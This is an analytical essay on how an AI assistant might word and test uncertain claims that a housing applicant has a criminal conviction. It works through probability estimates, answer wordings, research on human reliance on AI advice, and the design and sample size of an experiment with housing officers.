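OpenAI's 2024 terms of use similarly prohibited users from using output about a person to make decisions that could materially affect that person, such as housing or employment decisions. This may help OpenAI argue that the officer is to blame. It protects Hale only if the officer reads and obeys the terms, or if OpenAI has the assistant decline such questions.

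An invented example shows how different the two kinds of protection are. Suppose an assistant attributes other people's convictions to 100 applicants, and each of them loses a flat. Two find out and sue, each with a 50% chance of winning $100,000. The company can then expect to pay $100,000 (2 × 0.5 × $100,000).

| What the company does | Applicants who lose a flat | Expected payments |
|---|---|---|
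| Nothing | 100 | $100,000 |
| Adds a disclaimer that cuts the chance of losing each suit to 10% | 100 | $20,000 |
| Compares birth dates and prevents 80 of the errors | 20 | $20,000 |

The last row assumes that lawsuits fall in proportion to errors. The disclaimer and the check then save the company the same amount, but the disclaimer costs almost nothing and helps none of the applicants. A company that cares only about its legal costs will choose the disclaimer.

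The check becomes the better choice for the company if courts give general disclaimers little weight. But the company could also reduce its payments by withholding every claim about people with common names, which may be cheaper than checking. To encourage checking in particular, courts could give more weight to steps the company took on the claim itself, such as comparing identifiers, showing them in the answer, and promptly correcting reported mistakes. Each step would also help an applicant who never sues.

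## Writing an answer and testing it

A company that wants to protect applicants has to combine the estimate, the wording and the checks in one answer, then test how housing officers use it. Suppose an officer asks whether Martin Hale has a criminal record, and gives his region and his approximate age, 50. The assistant finds one newspaper report, from March 2019, that a court convicted a Martin James Hale, then 43, of fraud. The ages fit, but the assistant does not know the applicant's middle name.

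### How likely the whole claim is

With five Martin Hales in the region, the age match makes it about 71% likely that the applicant is the convicted man. Assume that the newspaper report is right with probability 0.95 and that the assistant has summarised it correctly with probability 0.90. The chance that the whole claim is true is then

0.714 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.61, or about 61%.

That counts as "likely" on ODNI's scale in ICD 203, yet about four in ten such claims would be false. The table shows how the result changes depending on what the assistant has checked.

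| What the assistant has checked | Right man | Report right | Summary right | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and region | 20% | 95% | 90% | 17% ("very unlikely") |
| Age as well | 71% | 95% | 90% | 61% ("likely") |
| Age and middle name | 98% | 95% | 90% | 84% ("very likely") |
| The same, plus the court's own record | 98% | 98% | 98% | 94% ("very likely") |

Only the last row passes the 90% threshold for a claim that does nine times as much harm when false as good when true. Checking identity alone is not enough, as in the earlier example.

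Multiplying the three probabilities assumes that the errors are independent. ICD 203 directs analysts to explain how a judgment would change if an assumption proved wrong. If the three errors never occurred together, their chances would add up to 44% (29% + 5% + 10%), and the claim would be 56% likely. If the two less likely errors occurred only when the assistant also had the wrong man, the claim would be 71% likely. Errors probably cluster, since an assistant that mistakes a witness for the defendant may also give the witness's age. But the claim stays below the threshold in either case, and with only name and region it stays between 5% and 20%.

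The number of Martin Hales matters more. If there were ten in the region, the 61% would fall to 45%.

### Three versions of the answer

By the threshold rule, the assistant should not mention the conviction yet. It should ask for the applicant's middle name. But a search summary cannot wait for a reply, and some companies will state such claims anyway, so the wording still matters. A flat version might be:

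> Martin Hale has a conviction for fraud.

This sentence treats the two men as one, and it gives the officer no source, date or detail to compare with the form. A vaguely hedged version might be:

> Martin Hale may have been linked to fraud, according to online reports. AI can make mistakes, so please verify important information.

This is more cautious but hardly more useful. "May", "linked" and "online reports" are all too vague to show how strong the evidence is, and "verify" doesn't tell the officer what to verify. The name still appears without any sign that other men have it. The third version names the identifier that the assistant has not checked, and the next step:

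> I can't confirm whether the applicant has a criminal record. A newspaper reported in March 2019 that a court had convicted a Martin James Hale, then 43, of fraud. The region and age fit, but I have not compared middle names, and about five men in the region are called Martin Hale. I estimate a 60% chance that this conviction is the applicant's, so about 4 in 10 matches like this would be wrong. I suggest checking the middle name on the application form. If it is different, the conviction is another man's. If it is James, it would be best to ask the applicant about the report before you decide.

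| Wording | Reason for it |
|---|---|
| "I can't confirm" comes first | Some officers will read only the first line |
| "A newspaper reported in March 2019" | The officer learns that there is one source, and how old it is |
| "a Martin James Hale, then 43" | "A" leaves open who he is, and the details let the officer compare |
| "I have not compared middle names" | A list of matching details alone would make the match look stronger than it is |
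| "60%" and "4 in 10" | A round number suits a rough estimate, and the second figure shows how often the claim would harm the wrong man |
| "Check the middle name on the application form" | The officer already has the form, so the check takes seconds |
| "If it is James, ask the applicant" | A different name rules the applicant out, but a matching one still leaves the claim at 84% |

Some evidence supports building the answer around a check. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the answer. In a maze task, for example, people can quickly check a path the AI has drawn to the exit. Fok lists 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed this kind of check, and in all five people working with the AI did better than either did alone. People working with the AI also did better than either alone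 in three of the other 24, but in those three they did so even without the explanation. Fok decided which explanations counted as checkable, so another reader might classify a few of them differently.

The third version's length, about 100 words, is also a weakness. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made readers more confident in AI answers, whether or not the answers were right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem. Explanations raised its score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The third version could therefore make officers more convinced that Hale is a fraudster, which is a good reason to test it before using it.

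### Separating justified from unjustified reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is how often people's final decisions agree with the AI. But it also counts people who would have made the same decision without the AI. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people decide once alone and again after seeing the advice. They then calculate two rates:

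- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which people switch to the AI's answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which people keep their own answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both rates would be 100% for someone who always knew when to follow the AI. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on about 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were fake. The AI misjudged half of the reviews. Some participants saw only its verdict, and others also saw the words that had influenced it most.

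| What people saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 30% | 28% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 39% | 31% |

The second column is 100% minus relative self-reliance. People in the first group switched almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right, so they seem mostly to have stuck with their first answers. That would be a simpler explanation for their high self-reliance, 72%, than Schemmer and colleagues' interpretation that they could recognise wrong advice. Because one rate alone can mislead, a company should always report both.

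*To Rely or Not to Rely?* combines them by dividing the rate of switching to right advice by the rate of switching to wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell right advice from wrong. On logic problems, the ratio was 1.17 without any warning and 1.62 with a fixed disclaimer, which was the only significant improvement in that experiment. The disclaimer had no such effect on the estimation problems.

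*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, separately from their general willingness to take advice. The measure, *d′*, comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people distinguish a signal from noise. Across ten datasets, people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Converting each rate to a position on the normal curve and subtracting the second from the first gives a *d′* of only about 0.4, where zero would mean no ability to tell right advice from wrong.

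All of these measures depend on how the case turned out, so they can reward luck. An officer who turns Hale away after reading one sentence has made a bad decision even if Hale is the convicted man. Fok calls this kind of scoring "outcome-graded" and prefers "strategy-graded" reliance, which counts following the AI as appropriate when that was the better bet given what the person knew. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that outcomes alone can't distinguish reasoned reliance from blind compliance. A test therefore has to record what officers checked as well as what they decided.

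### The test

The participants should be people who make these decisions, such as housing officers, letting agents and small landlords. A computer randomly assigns each participant to one of the three versions, so the groups differ only by chance in experience and caution. A fourth group sees the same applications without an AI answer.

Each participant handles ten invented applications for a few flats. There should be more applicants than flats, because a real officer can usually pick somebody else. The assistant reports a fraud conviction for two of the applicants, but only one of them is the convicted man. Both answers follow the same template, so participants can identify the true match only by checking which application form has the convicted man's middle name. Each of these two applicants should be the true match for half of the participants and the false match for the rest, so that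 a more appealing application does not distort the result.

Participants also need a written policy, such as refusing anyone with a fraud conviction from the last ten years. Without this policy, a participant who believed the claim but thought an old conviction unimportant would look the same as one who doubted the claim.

The test records three things:

- **The decision.** Participants can offer a flat, refuse, or postpone the decision until they have made a check. The main result is the share of false matches they refuse.
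- **The checks.** Participants can compare the form, open the newspaper report, question the applicant or request an official record. The last two should involve a delay, as they would at work. The software logs each check and whether it came before the decision.
- **Recall a week later.** Participants write down what they remember about each applicant, how sure they are that he has a conviction, and what remained unchecked. If they remember "fraud" but not the missing middle name, the doubt will be gone by the time he applies again.

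Asking participants how much they trust the assistant cannot replace these records. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note recent evidence that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on an AI appropriately. People's confidence is also a poor guide. On the logic problems in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, it rose more after they had made the wrong choice about following the AI than after the right one.

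Schemmer and colleagues ask participants to decide alone before seeing the AI's answer. This design skips that step because, as they acknowledge, it may itself reduce overreliance, and because a busy officer would probably read the AI's answer straight away. Instead, the group without an AI answer shows how often people would refuse these applicants anyway. The share of true matches that participants refuse then stands in for AI reliance, and the share of false matches they don't refuse stands in for self-reliance.

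### How many people it takes

Suppose that participants who see the flat answer refuse 60% of the false matches, and that the company wants to detect a fall to 45% with the third version. It uses the 5% significance level, which means a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. It also wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of people needed for each version is roughly

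(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / (0.60 − 0.45)² = 7.85 × 0.4875 / 0.0225, or about 170.

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.842 to 80% power. The middle term measures how much yes-or-no decisions vary by chance, and the last is the square of the difference that the company wants to detect. Detecting a difference half as large would therefore take about four times as many people. Three versions and the group without AI would need about 680 people in total. A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 173 people per group. The 60% is a guess, and the company should replace it with a figure from a small pilot.

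However, 170 people per version are enough only to show that wrongful refusals fell. Showing that they fell by more than rightful refusals did takes more people, because the company has to compare two changes, each with its own random variation. It needs about 280 people per version if rightful refusals stay at 80% and each person's two decisions are unrelated.

The company could recruit fewer people by giving each of them several false matches. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* did something like this, collecting about 200 answers to each kind of problem from the 100 people in each condition. But someone who is cautious about one match will tend to be cautious about the next, so two decisions from one person provide less information than one decision from each of two people. A participant who catches one false match will also look harder for the next, which real officers have less reason to do.

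A two-sided test like this one can also detect harm, and the company should take that possibility seriously. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and classed the effect on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and absent in six. They also found no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance, so the company should choose its measures before it sees the data. Otherwise, it may report whichever measure gives the most favorable result.

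### When fewer refusals still mean failure

Here are three invented results, all of which show the fall from 60% to 45% that the test looks for:

| Result | False matches refused | True matches refused | Ratio | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | 60% | 80% | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| Warning that cuts both by a quarter | 45% | 60% | 1.33 | 0.38 |
| Warning that cuts both by 15 points | 45% | 65% | 1.44 | 0.51 |
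| Warning that mainly affects false matches | 45% | 78% | 1.73 | 0.90 |

Only the last warning makes officers better at telling the two kinds of match apart. The ratio needs careful interpretation because in the third row it rises although *d′* falls.

As the earlier example of 100 applicants showed, a warning fails if it lowers reliance on true and false matches equally, because it doesn't help officers tell them apart. The company could get the numbers in the second row without any warning, by hiding a quarter of its answers at random. People also react to warnings that carry no information. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) describes experiments in which participants kept responding to a red or green light unrelated to the state of the system. A drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence that officers have understood the doubt.

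*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure this failure. It measures the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely separately from the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose there are 100 true and 100 false matches, and an officer gains one point for each rightful refusal and loses nine for each wrongful one. An ideal officer, who checks every form and gets every case right, scores 100. With the flat answer, officers refuse 80 true matches and 60 false ones and score 80 − 540 = −460, which is 560 points short of the ideal.

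If the officers had made the same 140 refusals but chosen as well as possible, they would have refused all 100 true matches and 40 false ones and scored −260. So they lose 360 points by refusing too many people and 200 by refusing the wrong ones. With the warning that cuts both rates by a quarter, they lose only 45 points by refusing too many people but 400 by refusing the wrong ones. The total loss is smaller, so the warning does some good, but the officers become worse at choosing whom to refuse.

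Even the best result in the table would not justify telling the officer about Hale's supposed conviction at 61% confidence. Suppose the harm of stating a claim is proportional to the wrongful refusals it causes, and the benefit to the rightful ones. If wrongful refusals fall from 60% to 45% and rightful ones hardly change, the harm falls from nine times the benefit to about seven times, and the threshold falls only from 90% to about 87%. Wrongful refusals would have to fall to about 10% for the 61% claim to meet the threshold. Unless a test shows a fall that large, the assistant should ask for the middle name before it mentions fraud.
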